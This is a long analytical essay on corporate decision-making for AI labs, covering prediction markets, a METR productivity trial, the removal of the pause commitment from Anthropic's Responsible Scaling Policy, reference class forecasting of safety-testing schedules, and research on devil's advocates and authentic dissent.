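Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second prediction market in 2020, writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) that about 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022, but few managers would commit resources. Those in charge of forecasting demand for data centres mostly agreed that a market would improve accuracy, but accuracy was not their main concern because their forecasts were also used to divide scarce computers among parts of the business. Earlier, at the self-driving car company Waymo, Schwarz had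 shown a vice president some forecasts of safety measures. The vice president thought they would help divisions share information, but said his own division was trying to restrict it.

Schwarz partly blames himself for not finding out what managers needed. In 2022 his market included a question about when Google would build language models into its products. After ChatGPT was released, he realized that executives would rather have known what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do. Forecasts about competitors are also easier to introduce, because they embarrass nobody inside the company. But they are less useful against interest-driven belief, which is strongest about one's own projects.

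He reports that Anthropic announced an internal market in 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers", but leaves open whether it will influence the company's direction. A good way to find out would be to record, for each market, which executive will use the price and what price would change the plan.

### Developers' forecasts of their own speed

Forecasts are of little use if people judge the outcome by impression. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which the participants' impressions were badly wrong. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random, for each task,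 whether the programmer could use the tools.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their time on tasks by 24 percent, but the tasks for which they could use it took 19 percent longer. After the study, they still thought AI had reduced it by 20 percent. The researchers could measure the slowdown, which the programmers had not noticed, because of the random assignment.

The programmers' error is not clear evidence of interest-driven belief, because outside experts in economics and machine learning, who did none of the work, were further off, with forecast savings of 39 and 38 percent. But the trial shows that a team can sincerely misjudge its own productivity even after months of experience and without any obvious financial reason.

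The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) estimates that with the tools of late 2025, AI reduced task time by 18 percent for returning programmers from the original study (with a range from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for new recruits (from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR, which is redesigning the study, thinks AI probably did speed programmers up and that the true effect could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefited most. The original forecast of a 24 percent reduction may therefore have come closer to the truth within a year. Because the forecast was dated, we can still tell that it was wrong about the tools the programmers were using when they made it.

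AI labs need to measure this kind of speed-up because some of their safety thresholds depend on it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached a lower threshold for automated research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The METR trial suggests that a lab shouldn't rely on its engineers' sense of how much faster they work. It could instead time a random sample of tasks with and without the model, although fewer engineers may agree to work without it as the tools improve.

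### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known stopping condition in the AI industry was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. If a model was about to reach the next level before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

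The commitment was conditional from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the main reason. Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but thinks it likely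 enough to prepare for. It now presents some of its former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry and will not promise to follow them alone.

Williams and Freund report a second justification. Because reaching a threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is a general weakness of stopping conditions. If the condition is ambiguous and the people who judge it would suffer from the consequence, motivated reasoning can bias the measurement instead of the decision. Dropping the consequence removes that incentive, but also the constraint. Anthropic could instead have had somebody else do the measurement, or attached a milder consequence, such as a month's delay, to an earlier warning sign.

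The old rule seems to have had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits the policy with getting different parts of the company to work on protections, and it has kept the ones it built. Its claim is plausible because those protections took considerable effort, but again the evidence comes from the company itself.

#### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic replaced part of the old system with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The company promises to grade its progress publicly, keep old versions of the list online, and try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss any goals it has missed and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

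Public goals can create useful pressure, but their value depends heavily on the wording. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved its goals of launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are easy to check, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without reducing any risk. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which is an improvement if they include results. Adding a probability to each goal would also help, because readers could then distinguish a company that missed an ambitious goal it had given a 40 percent chance from one that missed a goal it had been 95 percent sure of meeting.

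Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because outside review of its Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances. They also think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators, but a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and defends the release will probably draw less. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

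Even so, they came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break or explain away. Their argument is reasonable if the old promise had no influence. But if that promise had even a moderate chance of delaying a dangerous release, the Roadmap is a poor substitute, because missing one of its goals doesn't delay anything.

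Two conditions for delay remain in version 3.0. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it is developing, it will delay that model until it has a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their protections. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgment of its competitors, about which it expects to have limited information. The first stops applying when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It would be convenient for Anthropic to believe that a rival is close behind, and there will usually be some evidence that one is.

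#### Who may change the rule

Anthropic had revised the policy several times before it removed the pause. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. In the same revision, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its best tests changed too often, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of company insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to withstand.

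Some revisions made the rules stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for automated AI research in 2024 and for weapons development by states in 2025. By May 2026, when its policy was at version 3.3, it had also given its oversight trust more power over outside reviews. Each of the looser rules may have been justified. But outsiders cannot easily tell a good reason from a convenient one, and neither can insiders if their belief is sincere. The heart researchers, for example, could sincerely have decided after seeing the data that a different outcome was the important one.

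Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight trust. Anthropic publishes each new version with a record of the changes, so it can't quietly alter an old promise. However, it may publish a change on the day it takes effect. It could therefore find that a model fails a condition, revise the condition and release the model within a week without breaking its own policy.

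A lab could close this gap without giving up the right to revise its rules. It could require a waiting period of, say, 90 days before a looser condition takes effect, and judge any model already in testing by the old condition. It could also publish, with each release, what the previous version of the policy would have required. The board would then at least see if, for example, the old rule would have delayed three releases in a row and the new one delayed none.

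## Checking a plan against the record of similar cases

A company that keeps dated forecasts can see how wrong they were and use that record to correct its next plan. People usually plan a project by listing the tasks and estimating how long each will take or how much it will cost. This is called the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and judging the plan by how similar past cases turned out. This doesn't involve predicting the specific events that will affect the project, as Bent Flyvbjerg explains in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). A planner can know that most projects of a certain kind finish late without foreseeing a strike or a software fault.

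The outside view is useful against interest-driven belief because motivated reasoning depends on ambiguity. A team can argue for weeks about how long a new safety test should take, but it has much less room to argue about when an earlier one ended. Reference class forecasting applies this idea by adjusting an estimate according to the spread of estimation errors in comparable past projects (the reference class). Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from construction.

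### Adjusting a testing schedule

Suppose an AI lab plans ten weeks of safety testing before it releases a model.

1. Choose the reference class. The lab might take every round of pre-release testing it has completed. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), call this choice a matter of "both art and science".
2. Collect the original estimate and the actual result for each case. Finding valid data is usually the slowest part of the work. The lab finds ten rounds for which it still has the schedule that managers first approved.
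3. Calculate the errors and put them in order. The ten rounds overran by 0, 10, 20, 25, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 150 percent.
4. Choose an acceptable chance of overrun. A lab that can easily postpone its launch might accept an even chance. One that has promised customers a date might want the chance to be closer to one in five.
5. Adjust the estimate. The median overrun, halfway between the fifth and sixth cases, is 45 percent, which turns ten weeks into 14.5. The eighth of the ten cases overran by 80 percent, which gives 18 weeks.

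Eighteen weeks would have been enough for eight of the ten earlier rounds, but the chance that the next round takes longer is about 27 percent, rather than 20. If the next round resembles the others, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 11 positions before, between and after them when they are ranked by length, and three of those positions are above the eighth case. A small class also makes the estimate unstable, because one unusual case can move it by weeks. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that updated the British government's figures, considers fewer than 20 cases too small for proper reference class forecasting in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). It also writes that any data is better than none, so the lab can still use its ten cases as evidence that its ten-week plan is probably too short.

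*Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) recommends using the average overrun rather than the median to set reserves, because a few very large overruns can use up what all the other projects save. In the example, the average overrun is 53.5 percent, which brings the total to 15.4 weeks per round. A lab that scheduled every round at the median of 14.5 weeks would keep to its schedule about half the time but still run short of testing time over several years. The paper also warns against removing extreme cases before calculating the average. Leaving out the round that overran by 150 percent would lower the average to about 43 percent, but rounds like that one are a large part of the risk.

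Finally, the testing team may argue that the new round is less risky than the earlier ones. The team may be right, but the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls for "very robust, reliable and clear evidence" to justify departing from the earlier record. If the team expects new automated tests to save a month, for example, it should be able to show that they saved time on an earlier model.

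### The British record

In 2002 the British Treasury commissioned a study of 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. The study found that the projects had cost on average 38 percent more than estimated. The next year the Treasury made reference class forecasting mandatory for large projects, and planners have since had to add a percentage, called an uplift, to their cost estimates. The uplift is larger early in planning, when the government has only a strategic outline, and smaller by the time it approves the full business case.

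De Reyck and colleagues compared the official uplifts for transport projects with the average overruns that Oxford Global Projects found in its much larger dataset. Each table cell gives the official uplift first, then the average overrun.

| Type of project | Strategic outline | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44% / 48% | 15% / 25% | 3% / 22% |
| Rail | 66% / 56% | 18% / 33% | 4% / 30% |
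| Bridges and tunnels | 66% / 55% | 23% / 32% | 6% / 28% |

The reviewers think a difference in starting estimates may explain why the government's uplift looks far too small in the last column. Planners at that stage usually apply the uplift to an estimate that already includes an allowance for risk, while the consultancy measured overruns against the estimate without that allowance.

The early-stage figures are less trustworthy than the others. Oxford Global Projects reports that the median overrun stays the same throughout planning and only the extreme cases become milder, which would mean that more detailed planning does little to reduce a typical project's overrun. But the overrun that 80 percent of projects stay within is exactly 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline, for all four project types (roads,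 rail, bridges and tunnels, and buildings). Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so the consultancy probably applied one common adjustment. The reviewers also noticed that several values in different categories were identical, in one case to 13 decimal places.

De Reyck and colleagues found the analysis rigorous overall, but they could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They also wanted the consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, to compare the method's predictions since 2004 with what projects had actually cost. That check would have been valuable because the firm holds the database that Flyvbjerg began and has a stake in the conclusion that his method works. Official uplifts can also go unchallenged for a long time. For IT projects, the government was still using an early-stage uplift of 200 percent, although the average overrun in the new data was 69 percent,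 and the reviewers suspected that the old figure might never have been accurate.

#### Britain compared with the United States

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) is the best attempt to measure the policy's effect. It covers 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 percent, compared with 38 percent in the Treasury's study. Park also examined 68 American projects from the same period, whose planners had simulated cost risks but not used reference class forecasting. The British budgets were supposed to have a 50 percent chance of being sufficient, and 62 percent of the projects stayed within them. The American budgets were supposed to have a 70 percent chance, but only 53 percent of those projects stayed within budget.

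The comparison over time is weak evidence that the method caused the improvement. The government no longer held the records of earlier projects, so Park relied on the average from the Treasury's study, which covered public projects in general, not only transport. Anything else that changed in British construction after 2003 could also have contributed. The comparison with the United States partly addresses this problem, but the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the American standard of caution, the difference in average overrun was statistically significant for all projects together but not for roads alone, which made up 88 percent of the sample.

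The study also leaves out cancelled projects and cost increases that came before a design was complete. Individual projects still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, so an accurate average is a poor guide to any one project.

A lower overrun doesn't mean that a project cost less, either. The budgets in the study included reserves, and a larger reserve reduces the overrun even if the builders spend the same amount. The lower overruns are still a success, because the method is meant to produce realistic budgets. The uplift was compulsory, so it changed actual budgets and not only what people said in meetings. But Park's data cannot show whether ministers rejected any bad projects because of the higher estimates.

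A study of hydroelectric dams comes closer to that question. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes work by Jenkins and colleagues (2022) on 57 dams partly funded by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams whose costs exceeded their benefits, but also some worthwhile ones, and the dams as a group would have performed no better economically. All 57 were built, so these rejections are hypothetical. Still, they show that a more pessimistic estimate can change a decision without improving it. An AI lab that delays every model by the same percentage could have the same problem.

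### Whether the cause of overruns matters

Flyvbjerg argues that bias is the root cause of cost overruns. His critics, especially Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, attribute them more to complexity, uncertainty and changes to a project after its approval. They have also accused his team of choosing data selectively and of measuring overruns from too early a date. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply that they used all the valid data they could find, and that 86 percent of the transport projects in their data had cost overruns. They add that Love himself had found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian projects.

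These figures show that overruns are common, but not why they happen. Even honest, unbiased estimates can produce a record of overruns. Suppose a company receives ten proposals, and each cost estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the company approves the two that look cheapest, it will tend to pick proposals whose costs were underestimated. The errors may cancel out across all ten, but the approved projects will still overrun on average. The International Transport Forum's *Tackling systematic cost overruns in infrastructure projects* (2015), a policy brief from an intergovernmental organization, cites a 2013 study by Eliasson and Fosgerau that demonstrated this effect.

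The same brief offers another explanation. Planners often estimate costs from the prices in old contracts, but builders may bid low and expect to earn their profit from extra work later. If the construction market changes, for example because a cartel breaks up, past overruns may be a poor guide to future ones.

Reference class forecasting works the same way whatever caused past overruns, as long as the cause continues. The ten testing rounds in the example overran by a median of 45 percent, and the forecast uses that figure whether the reason was wishful thinking, late changes to the models or the way managers chose between schedules. But a lab cannot infer from a record of delays whether its leaders hold interest-driven beliefs.

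#### When planners expect the adjustment

The cause of low estimates matters more once people know that someone will adjust them. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), considers the method promising when forecasters are honestly trying to get the figure right. He sees different barriers when the main problem is deliberate misrepresentation, because forecasters are still under pressure to give a low figure. Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky inspired the method, was more optimistic and told Park that it should reduce both kinds of error if independent agencies check the estimates. Park believes the British results support Kahneman, but the study did not measure how much of the original overrun was deliberate, so its results can't show which view is right.

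Cantarelli and colleagues note that a project's sponsors can submit a lower first estimate when they know an uplift will follow. In the example, a team that wants a ten-week schedule and expects the lab to add 80 percent could propose 5.6 weeks. The resulting overrun would eventually enter the reference class and increase the next uplift, but the team could then lower its estimate again. The review recommends that one group produce the estimate and another adjust it. This separation makes it harder to tamper with the uplift, but it doesn't prevent a low first estimate. The lab should therefore also score the unadjusted estimates, as it would any other forecast.

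An opposite worry is that a larger budget encourages people to spend it. According to an International Transport Forum brief, which gives no figures, the British government itself questioned the uplift for this reason. Cantarelli and colleagues found no good evidence on what happens to projects after an uplift. Using up the extra allowance is less of a problem in AI safety testing than in road building, because the model may need more testing. But a team could also fill the extra weeks with easy tests that make the release look safer. The lab could schedule ten weeks, hold eight in reserve, and ask the team to explain what it will test before releasing any of the reserve.

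The review finds substantial evidence that the method improves estimates. Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg, while her co-author Jeffrey Pinto has criticized his approach. The favourable evidence includes studies of 420 Turkish building projects, where adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the original ones. But Themsen (2019) followed a Danish project costing several billion kroner and concluded that the method had not improved its estimates, because the people who produced them were still under political pressure. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that the method needs someone independent enough to insist on the adjustment.

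### How to pick a flattering class

Interests can also influence the outside view, because someone has to judge which past cases resemble the plan. Suppose the team in the example leaves out the three longest testing rounds because a server failed during one, engineers changed the model during another, and the third involved an unusual kind of test. Each reason is plausible, but the median overrun of the remaining seven rounds is only 25 percent, so the estimate falls from 14.5 weeks to 12.5.

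De Reyck and colleagues make a similar point about changes in project scope, which planners often blame for overruns. Since the new project's scope may also change, its budget should allow for that. Likewise, the lab should exclude a testing round because of a server failure only if it has good reason to think that servers will not fail again.

People can also distort the errors without removing any cases. A project usually has several cost estimates from different dates, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that managers may supply the combination of estimate and outcome that makes them look best. Suppose managers plan 10 weeks for a testing round and it takes 18, an overrun of 80 percent. If they extend the plan to 17 weeks shortly before the end and the lab records only that version, the recorded overrun is 6 percent. Flyvbjerg's team measures from the budget at the formal decision to build,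 because it wants to know whether the decision-makers were well informed. An AI lab that wants to know the same thing should measure from the schedule its leaders had when they committed to a launch date.

Statistics alone can't determine which reference class to use. A broad class may include cases that have little in common with the new plan, while a narrow one may have too few cases to be reliable. Oxford Global Projects combined bridges with tunnels after finding no statistically significant difference between them. It also recommended international data for British bridges and tunnels, even though the six British projects had overrun by 60 percent on average, compared with 28 percent for the whole class. That difference was not statistically significant either, but six cases are too few to rule out a real one. Planners could therefore sincerely defend either the international class or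 the British one, depending on whether they wanted a low or a high estimate.

An organization can limit this freedom by writing down the rule for including cases before anyone looks at the overruns. Someone with no stake in the result should then apply the rule and show what a second reasonable class would have given. If one class gives 12.5 weeks and another gives 18, the leaders can at least see how much the result depends on the choice of class.

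### Classes for an AI lab

A lab's own testing schedules are probably the most useful reference class, because the tests, managers and commercial pressures are similar each time. The University of Oxford's *Reference Class Forecasting*, a forecast for a later tram line in Edinburgh, quotes Treasury guidance that adjustments should ideally be based on an organization's own record. The university instead used 152 light rail projects from its database. Most labs have too few major releases to provide even 20 cases, so they may need to include smaller models, whose tests are likely to be shorter. They could also pool their records with other labs, but Cantarelli and colleagues note that private companies are often reluctant to disclose such information.

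Incident counts can form a second reference class. For each earlier release, the lab would compare the number of serious incidents it expected in the first three months with the number it logged. If it usually logged twice as many as it expected, it should double its next forecast unless it can explain what has changed. However, a model with more users will tend to have more incidents, and better monitoring can raise the count even when the model is safer.

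Labs could easily check new safety promises against their record on past ones, but they rarely do. Someone would list every promise that had a deadline and record whether the lab met it on time, met it late, changed it or dropped it. The list should include changed promises because otherwise a lab could improve its record by rewriting a goal it was about to miss. Suppose a lab has met 12 of 20 promises on time. If its leaders are 95 percent sure that a new safeguard will be ready by June, they should explain why this promise is so much more likely to be met on time than the earlier ones were. Outsiders can do part of this work when a lab keeps old versions of its goals online, as Anthropic has promised to do with its safety roadmap.

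Novelty limits the use of past cases, but less than people tend to think. Although Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, it argues that new kinds of project are especially likely to benefit from the method, because planners are most prone to optimism and misrepresentation on such projects. This argument applies well to testing schedules. A model may have abilities that no earlier model had, but the lab has planned tests for unfamiliar models before and knows how late those tests finished.

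The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a lab has released 20 models without one, that record is still consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to about 14 percent per release. That is far too high to be reassuring, and the calculation assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the previous ones.

When no direct precedents exist, planners sometimes use cases from another field. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so Brown and colleagues (2024), as reported by Cantarelli and colleagues, recommend estimating the cost from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. A lab could estimate the cost or timing of a new safeguard in the same way. But an estimate of the chance that a model causes a disaster would depend largely on which comparison was chosen. Someone who wants to release the model could compare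 it with ordinary software, while someone who wants to delay it could compare it with early nuclear reactors. With either comparison, the lab would still need evidence about what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

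## Assigning a devil's advocate or seeking real disagreement

If everyone at a meeting wants to release a model, nobody may think to compare it with an early nuclear reactor instead of ordinary software. An organization can bring in the missing argument by assigning a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever he or she believes. It can also look for authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. A devil's advocate is easier to arrange because a company can appoint one even when everybody agrees. In experiments, a devil's advocate usually works better than no criticism, but authentic dissent tends to work better still.

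### Appointing a critic

Suppose an AI lab's product team proposes releasing a model to all customers on 1 June, and the executives who must approve the plan seem to like it. The lab could appoint a devil's advocate as follows.

1. Choose someone who understands the plan but did not help to write it, and whose bonus does not depend on it. Give the job to a different person for each major decision, so that colleagues don't come to see one employee as the person who always objects.
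2. Give the critic the full test results and permission to question the staff who ran the tests. A critic who receives only the team's presentation can criticize only what the team chose to include.
3. Hear the critique before the executives say what they prefer and before the company announces a date. The critic will need at least several days to prepare.
4. Require the executive who will approve the release to answer each objection in writing, either by changing the plan or by explaining why the objection doesn't justify a change.
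5. Compare the final date and conditions with those in the original proposal.

Researchers have tested the devil's advocate role far more than these details. The timing in step 3 comes from Lerner and Tetlock's review of research on accountability.

In dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan, which Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) calls a "counterposition". A devil's advocate might object that outside testers had only one week to attack the model's safeguards. A critic using dialectical inquiry would add a plan that assumes the safeguards are weak, such as releasing the model to 200 customers in June and to everyone in September if the safeguards hold. This makes it harder for the executives to dismiss the objection by saying there is no alternative. But the discussion may narrow to two plans when a third would be better, and the critic may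 become attached to their own plan.

An experiment in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) gives some support to the worry about narrowing. Groups that worked on a business case with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry. They also did better than groups that used the expert approach, in which nobody has the job of challenging the staff experts. Researchers usually compare both techniques with this traditional method. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes it as basing an organization's strategy on the experts' analyses and proposals.

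Early results on the two techniques conflicted, so Charles Schwenk combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis in 1990. According to a later review of research on team conflict by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. This supports appointing a critic when there would otherwise be none, but it doesn't show whether an appointed critic is as good as a real opponent. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that a devil's advocate also gives a discussion more structure, which could explain the better decisions even if the disagreement contributed nothing.

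### When the critic is playing a part

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the effects of authentic dissent, a devil's advocate and no dissent. People who faced authentic dissent had a greater share of original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and were more likely to change their attitudes. The devil's advocate led people to think of more support for their initial view, according to the study's abstract, which the blog post *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?* reproduces.

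If the same thing happens in a company, executives could leave a review more confident in a plan they already wanted to approve. Defending the plan against the critic may make them believe in it more, as arguing a case seems to have done for Spamann's law students.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate's real opinion matters. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and others did not know the advocate's view. An authentic dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

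In Nemeth's experiment, even a devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument had less effect than an ordinary dissenter. This complicates the common advice, given in Business Standard's *Book Extract*, that devil's advocacy works only if the critics mean what they say. The extract argues that someone playing a part has little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for points they did not believe, which made their objections less persuasive. Perhaps the label "devil's advocate" gives listeners an excuse to treat even sincere objections as part of a role. A lab with a real sceptic on its safety team should therefore ask that person to speak as a sceptic, without using the label.

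Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined how groups search for information before a decision. The 201 participants, employees and managers from businesses and public organizations, worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three had individually favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favoured option.

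The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. Groups whose members disagree are probably less sure of themselves and so more willing to look at unfavourable information. In an AI lab, executives who are confident that a model is safe may ask for one more test of a kind it has already passed, while executives who disagree about its safety have more reason to ask for the test most likely to show which of them is right.

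Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may also work well together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to stay with a losing course of action or put more into it. They had groups of three make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation was weaker in groups that had a devil's advocate as well as members with different preferences. The procedure may have given these groups time to explore a disagreement they would otherwise have settled quickly. Less persistence isn't always an improvement, though, because a project that is losing money can still be worth finishing.

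### Facts that only one person knows

Real disagreement can also bring out facts that would otherwise stay with one person. Suppose a security engineer at the lab knows that one safety test used an older version of the model, a support manager knows that some customers have found a way around a filter, and a lawyer knows that a regulator has started asking questions. None of them thinks their own fact justifies a delay, but the three facts together might. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which the best option becomes apparent only when group members combine what each of them alone knows.

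Groups are bad at pooling information that only some members have. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18 percent when the information was split so that no member could tell from their own share which option was best (a "hidden profile"). Facts that everyone knows come up more often because more people can mention them. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

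Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps. They analysed 135 groups of three students, each group choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. But in the hidden profile groups, each student learned three good and three bad points about the best candidate, and four good and two bad points about each of the others, so most students preferred a weaker candidate at first. The students recorded their preferences privately, and the researchers used those preferences to form the groups.

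| Members' views before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| All had the full information from the start | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong at first. On average, groups that started out disagreeing talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the information about the candidates, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that started out agreeing. In one of the groups that agreed, the members told each other their preferences and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. It made no difference to the final choice whether one member disagreed with the other two or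 all three preferred different candidates.

The benefit of disagreement alone is less certain than the table may suggest. The difference between 7 and 26 percent only just reached statistical significance. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found the opposite pattern: 12 percent of groups designed to disagree chose the best option, compared with 24 percent of those designed to agree. However, the information they handed out did not reliably produce the disagreement they intended. Even in the later study, about three quarters of the groups whose members disagreed, but where nobody preferred the best candidate, chose a weaker one.

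There is stronger evidence that it helps a group to have a member who is right from the start, although the researchers could not assign these members completely at random because the assignment depended on who happened to prefer the best candidate. A company can't know in advance which of its dissenters is right, but inviting people with different views makes it more likely to include one who is.

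A devil's advocate can help with hidden profiles too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. But the devil's advocate groups also had more affective conflict (personal friction between members), which the researchers warn could make the decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and think the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to discover from what each member knows.

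### Putting together a group that disagrees

The lab in the example could use these findings to form a group for the release decision.

1. Ask more people than the group needs to read the main evidence and write down privately which option they prefer and why.
2. Have somebody with no part in the decision choose the members, so that at least one of them prefers a different option from the rest. If everyone who read the evidence agrees, ask people in other departments before settling for a devil's advocate.
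3. Keep the preferences private at first, and begin the meeting with facts that other members may not know.
4. Ask the group to rank all the options instead of discussing only the favourite.
5. Have each member write down a final judgment before the group decides, and keep any remaining objections with the record of the decision.

*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews the research behind steps 3 and 4. In one experiment, telling members what the others preferred was enough to make their decisions worse. In another, ranking all the options improved decisions, but only when groups met in person.

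Klocke also tested whether training could replace disagreement in groups whose members think alike. He taught some groups about common mistakes in group decisions and had them do an exercise that demonstrated the problem. Trained groups discussed more information and were less biased toward the options they had initially preferred, but they didn't make better decisions. Among groups without training, those whose members disagreed made better decisions. Decision quality depended more on how individual members judged the information than on what the group discussed. A lab should therefore not assume that a new procedure works just because its meetings have become longer and more thorough.

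Both methods can turn into formalities. A manager may not tell the devil's advocate about the assignment until the evening before the meeting, or may choose a dissenter who disagrees only about the wording of the announcement. Reading the written answers can help a lab notice this. If the executives have rejected every objection in ten reviews in a row, the lab should ask someone else to check whether the objections were weak or the executives had already decided.

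### Disagreement in real companies

Disagreement has much worse results in studies of companies. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on strategic dissent, or disagreement among top managers about what their company's strategy is or should be. They conclude that it damages the managers' relationships, makes them worse at exchanging and using information, and leads to worse outcomes for the company. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, groups that disagreed exchanged more information.

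Part of the explanation may be that the disagreements differ in kind. Students who disagree about a pilot for half an hour have no shared history and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Managers who disagree about strategy may be competing for budgets and promotions, and they have to keep working together afterwards. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit of having different views before a discussion breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

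The direction of cause and effect is also less clear in companies. Nobody assigns disagreement to management teams at random, and managers have more to disagree about when their company is doing badly. Still, the evidence from 78 articles is a good reason not to fill a management team with people who disagree about the company's basic direction. It seems safer to seek disagreement about a particular decision, with a question that evidence can help answer and a deadline for the discussion.

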